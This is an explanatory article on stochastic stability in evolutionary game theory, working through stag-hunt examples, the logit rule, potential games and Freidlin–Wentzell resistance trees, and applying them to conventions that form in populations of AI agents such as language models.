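# Stochastic stability and the long-run conventions of AI agent populations

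## Conventions, noise and the long run

Stochastic stability is a concept in evolutionary game theory, which studies how groups of players adjust their behaviour over time. It identifies the pattern of behaviour that a population shows most of the time when its members keep revising their choices and occasionally make mistakes. The idea dates from 1990, and economists soon used it to explain how customs form among people. The mathematics does not require the players to be human, so the theory also yields predictions for programs that choose repeatedly with some randomness, such as pricing algorithms that compete in one market or copies of a language model that must settle on a common word.

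### A convention and a stag hunt

Driving on the left would work as well as driving on the right if everyone did it, but where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching alone. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Young (1996) imagines that without such a rule, drivers would have to get out and negotiate who takes which side whenever two vehicles met. His example of conflicting conventions is the railways of New South Wales and Victoria, which long used different gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way.

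Mathematically, a convention is a state in which everyone makes the same choice and no one gains by changing alone, although another common choice would also have worked. Keeping left and keeping right are equally good, but some conventions are better than others. The usual model for those is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 5. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

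| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunters choose stag and one where both choose hare. In each, neither hunter gains by switching alone. Switching from stag to hare lowers a hunter's payoff from 5 to 3, and switching from hare to stag lowers it from 3 to 0. Stag is the payoff-dominant convention, the one that gives everyone the highest payoff.

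If hunters in a larger group meet in random pairs and a share *x* of the others hunts stag, stag earns 5*x* on average and hare still earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when *x* is above 0.6. A hunter who thinks a partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, which makes hare risk-dominant. The payoffs alone do not determine which convention a population will follow, since each sustains itself once it is in place.

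### From mistakes to long-run shares

At each step, one of five hunters, chosen at random, reconsiders what to hunt. That hunter looks at what the other four are doing and takes the better option with probability 95% and the worse one with probability 5%, however much payoff the mistake loses. This pattern is called uniform mistakes; under the main alternative, the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. The state of the population is the number of stag hunters, from zero to five. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, which makes the process a Markov chain.

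Stag is the better choice for a hunter when at least three of the other four hunt it, since two out of four, or 50%, is not enough. Starting from all-hare, the group therefore needs three mistakes, with no correction in between, to reach a state from which best replies alone can take it to all-stag. Going from all-stag back to all-hare takes two mistakes. If nobody ever made a mistake, the group would stay in the first convention it reached. With any chance of error, the group can get from any state to any other, so it eventually leaves every convention and later returns to it.

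A chain of this kind has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state over a very long run, wherever it began. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm describes the typical motion as long visits to one stable region and sudden jumps to another. The shares depend on how rare jumps in one direction are relative to jumps in the other, even when both are extremely rare.

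With five hunters the calculation is short. The count changes by at most one at a time, so in the long run the group must go from two stag hunters to three as often as it goes from three to two, and likewise for every neighbouring pair of counts. Multiplying these balances together, with *m* for the chance of a mistake, gives

share of time at all-stag ÷ share of time at all-hare = *m*³(1 − *m*)² ÷ *m*²(1 − *m*)³ = *m* ÷ (1 − *m*).

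The numerator contains the three mistakes and two best replies on the way up, and the denominator contains the two mistakes and three best replies on the way down. At a 5% mistake rate, the ratio is 1 to 19. The table also gives the average number of revisions the group needs to get from one convention to the other, including revisions in which the hunter changes nothing.

| Chance of a mistake | Time at all-hare | Time at all-stag | Revisions, hare to stag | Revisions, stag to hare |
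|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 3.9% | 4,500 | 240 |
| 1% | 94% | 0.95% | 440,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 420 million | 420,000 |

As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends in all-hare approaches one, and the share it spends in all-stag approaches zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share of time does not approach zero as the noise goes to zero. In this game, all-hare is therefore stochastically stable and all-stag is not, although all-stag gives everyone a higher payoff.

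The definition goes back to *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990), which showed that it differs from two older ideas of stability: the attractor of a dynamical system and the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small number of mutants cannot displace. Both hunting conventions are stable in these older senses, so neither idea can be used to choose between them. Two papers brought the new definition into economics in 1993. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) found that mutations that can recur in every period, as opposed to a single shock, drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players know only part of what others did in the past and sometimes err, but when errors are very rare, they still typically spend almost all of the time in one equilibrium.

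Real agents have some fixed amount of noise, and how well the zero-noise limit describes them varies from game to game. Sandholm works out a stag hunt with 100 agents, in which hunting hare pays 2, hunting stag together pays 3, and agents have a 5% chance of taking the worse option. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 88 agents hunt hare, so the limit is a good guide. In another of his examples, 100 agents copy successful neighbours in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. As the noise vanishes, the share of time they spend in one state, where everyone does the same thing, approaches 100%. But that share is under 5% when the noise term is one in 100,000, and 83% when it is one in ten million. When agents' error rate is known, the stationary distribution at that rate is a safer forecast than the limit.

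### Arrival, occupancy and waiting time

The convention a group reaches first can differ from the one it occupies most, and switching between them can take a long time. Suppose four of the five hunters start on stag and one on hare, with a 5% mistake rate. They reach all-stag before all-hare 89% of the time, but over the long run they spend less than 4% of their time at all-stag. Someone who stopped watching at the first consensus would usually record the convention that the theory rules out. The observation and the theory would both be correct, because the theory describes long-run behavior and not which consensus comes first.

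Starting points matter even more in large populations watched for a limited time. Sandholm presents the theorem behind this, which is that over any fixed period, a sufficiently large population almost certainly stays close to a smooth path determined by its starting state. The rare jumps dominate its behavior only over much longer periods.

Many experiments with AI agents measure whether a population reaches a convention, not how much time it spends in each convention over the long run. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates agents that meet in pairs and try to produce the same one of two words. Each run lasts up to 100,000 rounds, with as many pairwise meetings per round as there are agents, and a population that has not crossed the consensus threshold by the end counts as non-converged. Estimating the long-run shares of time would require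 either runs long enough to contain many switches in both directions or a way to compute the shares from the agents' measured choice probabilities.

When agents make fewer mistakes, the long-run prediction becomes sharper but takes longer to come true. In the five-hunter table, cutting mistakes from 5% to 1% raises the long-run share of all-hare from 74% to 94%, but it also lengthens the average wait for the jump from stag to hare nearly twentyfold. Human customs also show long periods of stability followed by sudden change. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, gives the example of foot binding, which lasted for many centuries in China and then almost disappeared within one generation.

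### Where AI agents get their noise

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Answers can still vary at temperature zero, even without the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

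The researchers traced the differences to other users' traffic. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Once they had fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. A population of agents running at temperature zero on a server with a fixed order of addition would make no random errors, so the argument that noise eventually dislodges every convention would not apply to it.

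Experimenters cannot adjust the temperature of some commercial models, so they cannot lower the sampling noise towards zero and observe the effect. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that routes requests to many companies' models, the temperature setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. LiteLLM, a software library for calling different models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as returning an error for any temperature other than the default. Researchers can still measure these models' response curves, which give the probability that an agent picks an option as a function of how many others hold it, by asking the same question many times.

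Agents make errors because their outputs are sampled, and they adapt through memory. In most experiments with language models, the weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, and whatever an agent learns about the others is kept in its prompt. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) therefore stores the model's probability for each word under every possible memory state, and its simulated agents draw from that table without calling the model again. Because these probabilities are fixed, the population can be modeled as a Markov chain, but the chain's state has to include every agent's memory, not just a count of the words the agents said last.

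Reinforcement learners, which estimate each action's reward from experience, add noise on purpose. A common design chooses the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with some small probability, so its noise is close to uniform mistakes. Designers often reduce that probability as learning goes on. The transition probabilities then change over time, and the chain may stay permanently in whatever state it is in when exploration ends.

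Agents can also train while they interact. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), neural agents form naming conventions through training updates, in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Each agent took part in 100,000 interactions on average, for a total of 500,000 in the smallest population and 50 million in the largest. By the end, agents communicated successfully in 99% of cases in the smallest population, 97% in the middle one and 96% in the largest. The state of the chain here consists of all the weights of all the agents, which is far too many numbers for anyone to calculate a stationary distribution directly.

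Developers also replace whole models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* covers the move from earlier Claude models and includes a command that has an AI coding tool rewrite a project for the new model. If every agent in a population runs on the same model, replacing it changes every agent's choice probabilities on the same day. It is better to treat the replacement as the start of a new Markov chain than as a mistake within the old one.

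### What a prediction assumes

Five features of a population decide whether a calculation like the one for the hunters carries over to it.

- The revision rule gives an agent's probability of each choice when its turn comes. Sandholm constructs a game with two choices in which uniform mistakes favour one convention and the logit rule favours the other, so a rough idea of how often agents err may not be enough.
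- The hunters revise one at a time. If all five reconsidered at once, the count could leap from zero to five in a single step, and the balance between neighbouring counts would no longer give the long-run shares.
- Each hunter responds to all the others. Young's survey of social norms describes an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli in which people earned a reward for giving a face the same name as their partner did. On a ring, where subjects met only their nearest neighbours, five local names had formed by round 10 of a representative run. Where anyone could meet anyone, a single name had displaced all the others by round 24.
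- Mistakes are independent. Three separate 5% mistakes in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000. If a flaw in a shared model makes three agents err together, the figure could be as high as 1 in 20.
- There is enough time. Suppose each of the five hunters reconsiders once an hour and errs 1% of the time. The average wait for a jump from stag to hare is then a little over five weeks, and for a jump from hare to stag about ten years. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, from Amazon's cloud business, gives a launch date of 16 April 2026 and guarantees the model's availability only until 16 April 2027.

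## Two conventions when agents revise one at a time by the logit rule

The five hunters made mistakes with the same probability however much payoff they lost. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In many games, a short formula then gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, introduced the rule to the study of noisy populations, for players who respond only to their neighbours. The title refers to the field of physics where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

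### The logit rule

An agent that follows the logit rule picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). For a hunter, that means

probability of stag = exp(β × stag payoff) ÷ [exp(β × stag payoff) + exp(β × hare payoff)].

The agent responds only to the difference between the two payoffs, and the precision, β, determines how strongly. At β = 0 the agent chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best reply. At β = 1, a hunter whose only partner hunts hare would lose 3 by choosing stag, and chooses it 4.7% of the time. If that partner hunts stag, the hunter would lose only 2 by choosing hare, and chooses it 11.9% of the time.

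*Population Games* (Blume, 1995) traces this kind of random choice to work in psychology in 1927. Economists have justified it on the grounds that people experiment, that their tastes vary, or that their reasoning has limits the model leaves out. Language models draw tokens by the same formula, with their internal scores in place of payoffs and the temperature in place of 1/β. Those scores need not follow the payoffs of any game, so whether a language model plays the stag hunt by the logit rule has to be measured.

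### The potential of the stag hunt

Some games have a potential, which is a single function of all the players' choices. When one player switches, the potential changes by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory of these potential games in 1996. For two hunters, one valid potential is 3 when both hunt hare, 2 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. The table shows the check for every possible move.

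| Move by one hunter | That hunter's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| From both hunting hare, one switches to stag | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| From a mismatch, the stag hunter switches to hare | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| From both hunting stag, one switches to hare | 5 → 3 | 2 → 0 |
| From a mismatch, the hare hunter switches to stag | 3 → 5 | 0 → 2 |

The potential ranks the two conventions differently from the hunters' combined payoff, which is 10 when both hunt stag and 6 when both hunt hare. The potential leaves out how a switch affects the partner, because a hunter ignores that effect when deciding whether to switch.

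Not every game has a potential. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whoever is losing can gain 2 by flipping their coin. Four such flips return both coins to where they started, but the players' gains add up to 8. A potential would have to rise by 8 and also return to its starting value, which is impossible. In the stag hunt, the gains over the same kind of round trip, from both hunting hare to both hunting stag and back, add up to −3 + 2 − 2 + 3 = 0.

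### From the potential to long-run shares

Suppose that at each step one of *N* agents, picked at random, chooses by the logit rule while the others keep their choices. Let *a* and *b* be two states that differ only in one agent's choice.

1. The chance of moving from *a* to *b* is (1/*N*) × exp(β × the agent's payoff in *b*) ÷ *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of exp(β × payoff) over that agent's options.
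2. The chance of moving back is (1/*N*) × exp(β × the agent's payoff in *a*) ÷ *Z*. The value of *Z* is the same in both directions, because the agent faces the same choices by the others.
3. Dividing the first chance by the second leaves exp(β × the agent's gain from moving to *b*).
4. In a potential game, that gain equals the potential of *b* minus the potential of *a*.
5. If each state's share of time is proportional to exp(β × potential), then the share of *a* times the chance of moving to *b* equals the share of *b* times the chance of moving back.

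The equality in step 5 is detailed balance. When it holds for every pair of states, each state loses exactly as much probability to every other state as it gains from it, so the shares stay constant and form a stationary distribution. This distribution is the only one, because the logit rule always gives every option some chance of being chosen. The process is also reversible, meaning that it "looks the same", in Sandholm's words, whether time runs forward or backward.

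For two hunters at β = 1, the weights are exp(3) = 20.1 for both hunting hare, exp(2) = 7.4 for both hunting stag, and 1 for each of the two mismatches. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the long-run probabilities, which are 68% for both hunting hare, 25% for both hunting stag, and 7% for the two mismatches together. In the long run, 3.2% of all revisions move the hunters from both hunting hare to a mismatch, and 3.2% move them from a mismatch to both hunting hare. The corresponding figures for both hunting stag are 3.0% in each direction.

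| Precision (β) | Both hunt hare | Both hunt stag | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

In a potential game under this rule, the agents spend nearly all their time in the state with the highest potential as β grows large, so that state is the stochastically stable one. For two hunters, it is the risk-dominant convention.

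Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, adds that his earlier results still hold if the noise fades slowly enough, but fail if it disappears quickly. This matters for reinforcement learners whose designers reduce exploration over time.

### Twenty hunters

With 20 hunters, each earns their average payoff against the other 19. The potential of the group is the sum of the pair potentials divided by 19. There are 190 pairs, so all-hare has a potential of 190 × 3 ÷ 19 = 30 and all-stag has 190 × 2 ÷ 19 = 20. All-hare is therefore exp(10β) times as likely as all-stag in the long run, or about 22,000 times at β = 1. For *N* hunters the ratio is exp(β*N*/2), so doubling the population squares the ratio.

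This ratio compares two single states, and at β = 1 the group is often in neither. Each arrangement with exactly one stag hunter has a lower potential than all-hare, but there are 20 such arrangements, so the group spends 31% of its time with one stag hunter, the same as at all-hare. Hare hunters are in the majority 99.8% of the time and stag hunters 0.17%, a ratio of about 600 to 1.

At this level of noise, all-stag is hardly a convention. A hunter surrounded by stag hunters still picks hare 12% of the time, so if all 20 reconsidered from that state, two or three would leave. In the long run, the more stag hunters a state has, the rarer it is, up to all 20. At β = 2, the group spends 95% of the time at all-hare, but all-stag is now more common than the counts just below it. A group that starts at all-stag would tend to stay for a while, although all-hare is 485 million times as common in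 the long run.

The same calculation works on a network, where the potential is a sum over linked pairs. If every hunter has the same number of neighbours and earns the average payoff against them, all-hare is still exp(β*N*/2) times as likely as all-stag in the long run. A ring of 20 hunters has the same ratio of 22,000 to 1 as a group of 20 in which everyone meets everyone. The network does affect how likely the states in between are and how long a jump takes. If some agents have more neighbours than others, this potential no longer works with average payoffs, because a link counts for more at one end than at the other. It works again if payoffs are added up instead of averaged.

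### Long-run shares from any response curve

With two options, calculating long-run shares requires neither the logit rule nor a potential. Suppose *N* identical agents revise one at a time, and each responds only to how many of the others hold a given option. Their response curve gives the probability *p*(*k*) that a revising agent picks that option when *k* of the others hold it.

The number of adopters rises from *k* to *k* + 1 when one of the *N* − *k* non-adopters comes up for revision and picks the option. That agent sees *k* adopters among the others. The number falls from *k* + 1 to *k* when one of the *k* + 1 adopters comes up and drops the option, and that agent also sees *k* adopters among the others. As with the five hunters, the two crossings are equally frequent in the long run. If π(*k*) is the share of time with *k* adopters, then

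π(*k*) × (*N* − *k*) × *p*(*k*) = π(*k* + 1) × (*k* + 1) × [1 − *p*(*k*)],

and therefore

π(*k* + 1) ÷ π(*k*) = [(*N* − *k*) ÷ (*k* + 1)] × *p*(*k*) ÷ [1 − *p*(*k*)].

The chain is reversible for every response curve that stays strictly between 0 and 1. If *p*(0) were exactly 0, the population could never leave the state with no adopters. Blume's *Population Games* also explains in general terms that, with two choices, the count moves like a population with single births and deaths, and detailed balance determines its long-run distribution.

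A measured curve is therefore enough to compute the shares. Suppose an experimenter finds that four agents pick an option with probability 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% when none, one, two and three of the others hold it. Applying the formula step by step gives these shares:

| Number of adopters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 17% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 56% |

Over the whole range from 0 to *N*, the factors that count agents cancel, so the ratio between the two states of full agreement is the product of the odds, *p*(*k*) ÷ [1 − *p*(*k*)], over all *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. In this example the ratio is 3.3. For the five hunters with uniform mistakes, the odds are *m* ÷ (1 − *m*) three times and the inverse twice, so their product is *m* ÷ (1 − *m*), as before.

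Because the odds multiply, small measurement errors compound. If the true value of *p*(0) in the example were 5% instead of 10%, the ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.6. An estimate of a 5% probability from 100 queries has a standard error of about two percentage points, so experimenters need the most data on the rare choices near full agreement. The error also grows with population size. If an experimenter overestimates all the odds by 10%, the computed ratio is 1.5 times too high for four agents and almost 14,000 times too high for 100.

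The formula still works with one kind of memory, where agents favour whatever they currently hold. The experimenter then needs two curves, one for taking up the option and one for dropping it. The chance of taking it up replaces *p*(*k*), and the chance of dropping it replaces 1 − *p*(*k*). The count is no longer enough when agents have longer memories, differ from one another or can choose a third option.

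### Which convention a curve favours

Taking logarithms turns the product of odds into a sum. Under the logit rule, each term is β times the option's payoff advantage at that count. For the 20 hunters, stag's advantage runs from −3 when nobody else hunts it to +2 when everyone else does. The average is −½, so the 20 terms add up to −10, which again gives the ratio of 22,000 to 1. Under uniform mistakes, every term has the same size whatever the payoff difference, so the sum depends only on how many counts favour each option.

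These two ways of adding up can give different results, as in Sandholm's example of a game with 100 agents. Hare has a payoff of 2, and stag has a payoff of 7 times the square of the share of agents hunting it, so stag is better when that share is above 53%. Hare is better over the slightly wider range below 53%, and if agents have a 5% chance of taking the worse option, the population spends nearly all its time with at least 88 agents hunting hare. But stag's advantage above 53% is larger than hare's below it, and averaged over all shares, stag's payoff exceeds hare's by 1/3 of a unit. Under the logit rule with β = 4, the population spends virtually all its time with all 100 agents hunting stag.

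This example depends on the squared share. When agents meet in random pairs, payoffs are linear in the share, so the option with the longer stretch also has the larger total advantage. A corollary in Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* covers every rule under which agents usually take the better option and are never more likely to err when the loss is larger. In a large population with little noise, all such rules favour the risk-dominant convention in a two-option game with random pairing. In the running stag hunt, an experimenter who knows only that the agents follow some rule of this type can therefore predict which convention they will favour, but not how much of the time it will hold.

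Imitation can greatly change the share of time spent in each convention, even when the same convention wins. The same work by Sandholm covers agents who pick another agent at random and copy its choice with a probability that depends on payoffs. One extra agent per option never changes its choice, so no option disappears for good. For a family of such rules, the share of time at each count is proportional to exp(β × potential), without the factor for the number of arrangements. With 20 hunters at β = 1, the population then spends 95% of the time at all-hare instead of 31%. Deviations from all-hare start less often because the only stag hunter left to copy is the extra agent.

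### Institutions with different costs

Agents in real populations often differ, and a potential can account for differences that the count of adopters cannot. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (Dong and Wu, 2026) models financial institutions that decide whether to use a government's debt as their common reference, for example as collateral. An institution's benefit is the quality of the debt, *b*, times the share of institutions already using it. Quality combines how easily the debt trades with how much of its promised value a holder keeps. Each institution also pays a running cost for valuation and settlement systems, which varies by institution.

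With *n* institutions, the potential is *b*/*n* for every pair of users, minus the costs of all users. When an institution joins, the potential changes by *b*/*n* for each existing user minus the institution's own cost, which equals its private gain. The logit rule therefore again gives shares proportional to exp(β × potential). The state has to list which institutions have adopted, because ten adopters with low costs have a higher potential than ten with high costs.

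The model has two thresholds for quality. Above the first, a large network of users can sustain itself once it exists. Above the second, a large population with little noise also spends most of its time in that network. To see why the thresholds differ, suppose every institution had a cost of 1. A complete network would hold together once *b* exceeded 1, because each member's gain of *b* would exceed its cost. But the potential adds up the gains of institutions joining one after another, and on average they find only half the network in place. Their average gain is *b*/2 − 1, which is positive only when *b* exceeds 2. Dong and Wu prove that when the distribution of costs has a single peak, the second threshold is always higher than the first but less than twice as high.

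Between the thresholds, an established network can survive the loss of a few users and still be absent most of the time in the long run. More debt makes the market deeper but eventually leaves too little government backing for each unit of debt, so quality first rises and then falls as debt grows. A network can therefore sustain itself over a wider range of debt than the range in which it is the long-run outcome. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate either range for an actual government.

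It also examines payments that correct for the benefits to others that the potential leaves out. If each user receives a payment equal to the benefit it creates for the others, the potential becomes the total net benefit, and the long-run outcome is the best one for the group. In the two-hunter game, someone who joins a partner hunting stag raises that partner's payoff from 0 to 5. Paying each hunter in a stag pair an extra 5 would raise the pair's potential from 2 to 7, making both hunting stag 55 times as likely in the long run as both hunting hare at β = 1. Any payment above 1 would reverse the ranking. A temporary payment can help a network grow past the size at which it sustains itself, but it cannot change the long-run shares, which depend on the payoffs that remain after the payment ends.

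### Agents that see only a few others

So far, the hunters have known what everyone else was doing. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies agents that observe a few others at random, treat the sample as the whole population, and then apply the logit rule. Suppose 10% of a large population hunts stag and β = 1. A fully informed hunter picks stag 7.6% of the time. A hunter who sees only one other agent has a 90% chance of seeing a hare hunter, in which case it picks stag 4.7% of the time. It has a 10% chance of seeing a stag hunter, in which case it picks stag 88% of the time. Overall, it picks stag 13% of the time.

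Sampling thus makes agents more likely to choose the option that is currently worse, because a sample that overstates that option's popularity raises its chances of being chosen by more than a sample that understates it lowers them. When everyone makes the same choice, every sample is accurate, so sampling does not change the chance that the first agent deviates.

In a finite population, sampling changes only the response curve, so the one-step formula still applies. If each of the 20 hunters sees only one other hunter and β = 1, all-hare is only 92 times as likely as all-stag in the long run, compared with 22,000 times under full information. Stag hunters are in the majority 16% of the time instead of 0.17%. An experimenter who knew the payoffs and β but assumed that the agents saw everyone would be badly wrong about the long-run shares.

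Osawa's own results concern the average motion of a very large population. In the running stag hunt, with samples of one or two, the population has a single resting point, which it approaches from every start. With samples of one, 28% of agents hunt stag at this point when β = 1 and 0.7% when β = 5, so the point approaches all-hare as the noise disappears. With samples of three or more, there are two stable resting points when the noise is small, one near each convention.

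The difference comes from the effect of a single hare hunter in the sample. Hare is the better choice when more than 40% of the others hunt it. One hare hunter is 50% of a sample of two, which is enough to make hare look better, but only 33% of a sample of three, which is not. With samples of one or two, a large population that starts at all-stag therefore drifts to hare without needing a rare run of mistakes. Osawa connects this to Kreindler and Young's 2013 finite-population model, in which agents also sample before a logit choice. With samples of three or more, and a large enough payoff advantage for the new option, the expected number of revisions per agent before half the population adopts it stays bounded, however large the population.

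## Three conventions under two kinds of noise

When agents choose between two options and meet in random pairs, uniform mistakes and the logit rule favour the same convention in a large population. With three options, they can favour different ones. Young's 1993 paper on the evolution of conventions contains an example, a game with these payoffs:

| Your choice | The other picks 1 | The other picks 2 | The other picks 3 |
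|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each option is the best reply to itself, so the game has three conventions, with payoffs of 6, 7 and 8. Convention 3 has the highest payoff and also risk-dominates each of the other two in a pairwise comparison. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose 2 or 3, option 3 averages 6.5 and option 2 averages 6. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose 1 or 3, option 3 averages 4 and option 1 averages 3. Still, a large population with rare uniform mistakes is nearly always at convention 2, although under the logit rule it is nearly always at convention 3.

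### Adaptive play and the mutation model

Young's agents follow a process called adaptive play. In each round, one player is drawn at random for each of the game's two roles. Each player looks at a random sample of *s* plays from the last *m* rounds, works out how often the other side chose each option, and picks the best reply to those frequencies. With a small probability, the player chooses at random instead. The state of the process is the full record of the last *m* rounds.

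Without mistakes, adaptive play settles down if the sample is small enough relative to the memory and the game is weakly acyclic. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of choices, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. Once play has settled, everyone has played their part of one equilibrium "for as long as anybody can remember", as *Coalitional stochastic stability* puts it. Sampling only part of the memory matters because two players with identical information can keep failing to coordinate, each switching to the choice the other has just abandoned. Players who draw different samples can break out of that pattern.

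In the model of Mailath and colleagues, each of *N* agents plays against all the others and adopts the best reply to what they did in the previous period only. All agents can adjust at the same time, and each has a small, fixed chance of mutating to another option. The number of agents on each option fully describes the state. In symmetric games with two options and two strict equilibria, the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

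We only need to compare the number of mistakes needed in each direction when there are two conventions, as with the five hunters. With a third convention, a population may pass through one convention on its way to another, so we have to compare all the routes together.

### Resistances and trees

The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a method for this while studying physical systems with small random disturbances, and Young adapted it to games. The method has four steps.

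1. Switch off the noise and list the states where the population can settle. Here, these are the three conventions.
2. For each ordered pair of conventions, find the cheapest sequence of mistakes that takes the population from one to the other. Best replies cost nothing. The total cost is the resistance.
3. For each convention, draw every tree that points to it. In such a tree, each of the other conventions has exactly one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows always leads to the target. With three conventions, each has three trees.
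4. Add up the resistances in each tree. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

The method uses an exact formula for any finite Markov chain in which every state can reach every other. A state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over all the trees that point to it, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. If a transition needs *r* mistakes, its probability shrinks like *m*<sup>r</sup> as the mistake rate *m* falls, so a tree's product shrinks like *m* raised to the total number of mistakes in the tree. As *m* approaches zero, the tree with the lowest total outweighs all the others.

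With five hunters, each tree has a single arrow. The arrow to all-hare requires two mistakes and the arrow to all-stag requires three, so the ratio of all-stag to all-hare shrinks in proportion to *m*³ ÷ *m*² = *m*. This agrees with the exact ratio when *m* is small.

### Counting mistakes

In Young's game, suppose everyone is at convention 3 and a share *p* of the agents err towards option 2. Option 3 then earns 8 − 3*p* and option 2 earns 5 + 2*p*, so option 2 becomes a best reply when *p* reaches 3/5. If they err towards option 1 instead, option 3 earns 8 − 8*p* and option 2 still earns 5, so option 2 becomes a best reply at *p* = 3/8. The move to convention 2 therefore takes the fewest errors when agents err towards option 1, because option 3 earns nothing against those agents, while option 2 earns 5 against them, as it does against agents who choose option 3.

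There is no such shortcut from convention 2 to convention 3, because errors towards option 1 lower the payoff of option 3 by more than that of option 2. The errors have to go towards option 3, which becomes the best reply when 2/5 of the agents have made them. The table lists all six resistances as shares of the population.

| From | To convention 1 | To convention 2 | To convention 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
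| Convention 1 | – | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| Convention 2 | 7/8 | – | 2/5 |
| Convention 3 | 5/6 | 3/8 | – |

Moving from convention 1 to convention 3 takes no more mistakes than moving from convention 2 to convention 3. When 2/5 of the agents choose option 3 by mistake, the best reply for the rest is option 2 at first. Once the rest have all switched to option 2, the 2/5 on option 3 are just enough to make option 3 the best reply.

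The cheapest trees are:

| Target | Cheapest tree | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 1 | 2 → 3 → 1 | 2/5 + 5/6 = 1.233 |
| Convention 2 | 1 → 2 and 3 → 2 | 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.500 |
| Convention 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525 |

Convention 2 has the lowest total, although convention 3 has a higher payoff and wins every pairwise comparison. A pairwise comparison includes only errors towards the rival option, so it leaves out the route from 3 to 2 that goes through errors towards option 1.

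The margin is narrow. In a population of 1,000, the totals are 500 mistakes for convention 2 and 525 for convention 3. In adaptive play, the same fractions apply to the sample, so with samples of 40 plays the totals are 20 and 21. With samples of five, rounding makes both totals three, and the theory no longer separates the two conventions.

### Adding up the payoff lost

Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake that loses a payoff of *L* shrinks like exp(−β*L*) as β grows, so the probability of a sequence of mistakes depends on the total payoff lost. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2021) assigns every uniform mistake a cost of 1 and every logit mistake a cost equal to the payoff the agent gives up by not choosing the best reply.

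Finding the most likely sequence of mistakes is harder when some mistakes are less likely than others, because the shortest sequence may not be the most likely. In *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2016) let the noise go to zero and then let the population grow. They measure how unlikely a sequence is with a sum over many small steps, and prove that this sum approaches an area under a curve, which is often much easier to calculate.

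In convention 2, the first agent to choose option 3 by mistake earns 5 instead of 7, a loss of 2. The loss for each further agent falls linearly to zero as the share choosing option 3 approaches 2/5. The summed loss per member of the population is the area of a triangle, ½ × 2 × 2/5 = 0.4, so the total payoff lost by *N* agents is about 0.4*N*.

From convention 3, the first agent to err towards option 2 loses 3, and the loss falls to zero once 3/5 of the agents have erred, so the total loss is ½ × 3 × 3/5 = 0.9. The route through option 1 needs only 3/8 of the agents to err, but the first loses 8 and the last still loses 2.75. Their average loss is 5.375, which makes the total 5.375 × 3/8 = 2.02. If a share *t* of the agents first errs towards option 1 and others then err towards option 2, the total loss is 0.9 + 3.2*t* − 0.6*t*². This is lowest when *t* is zero, so combining the two routes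 does not help.

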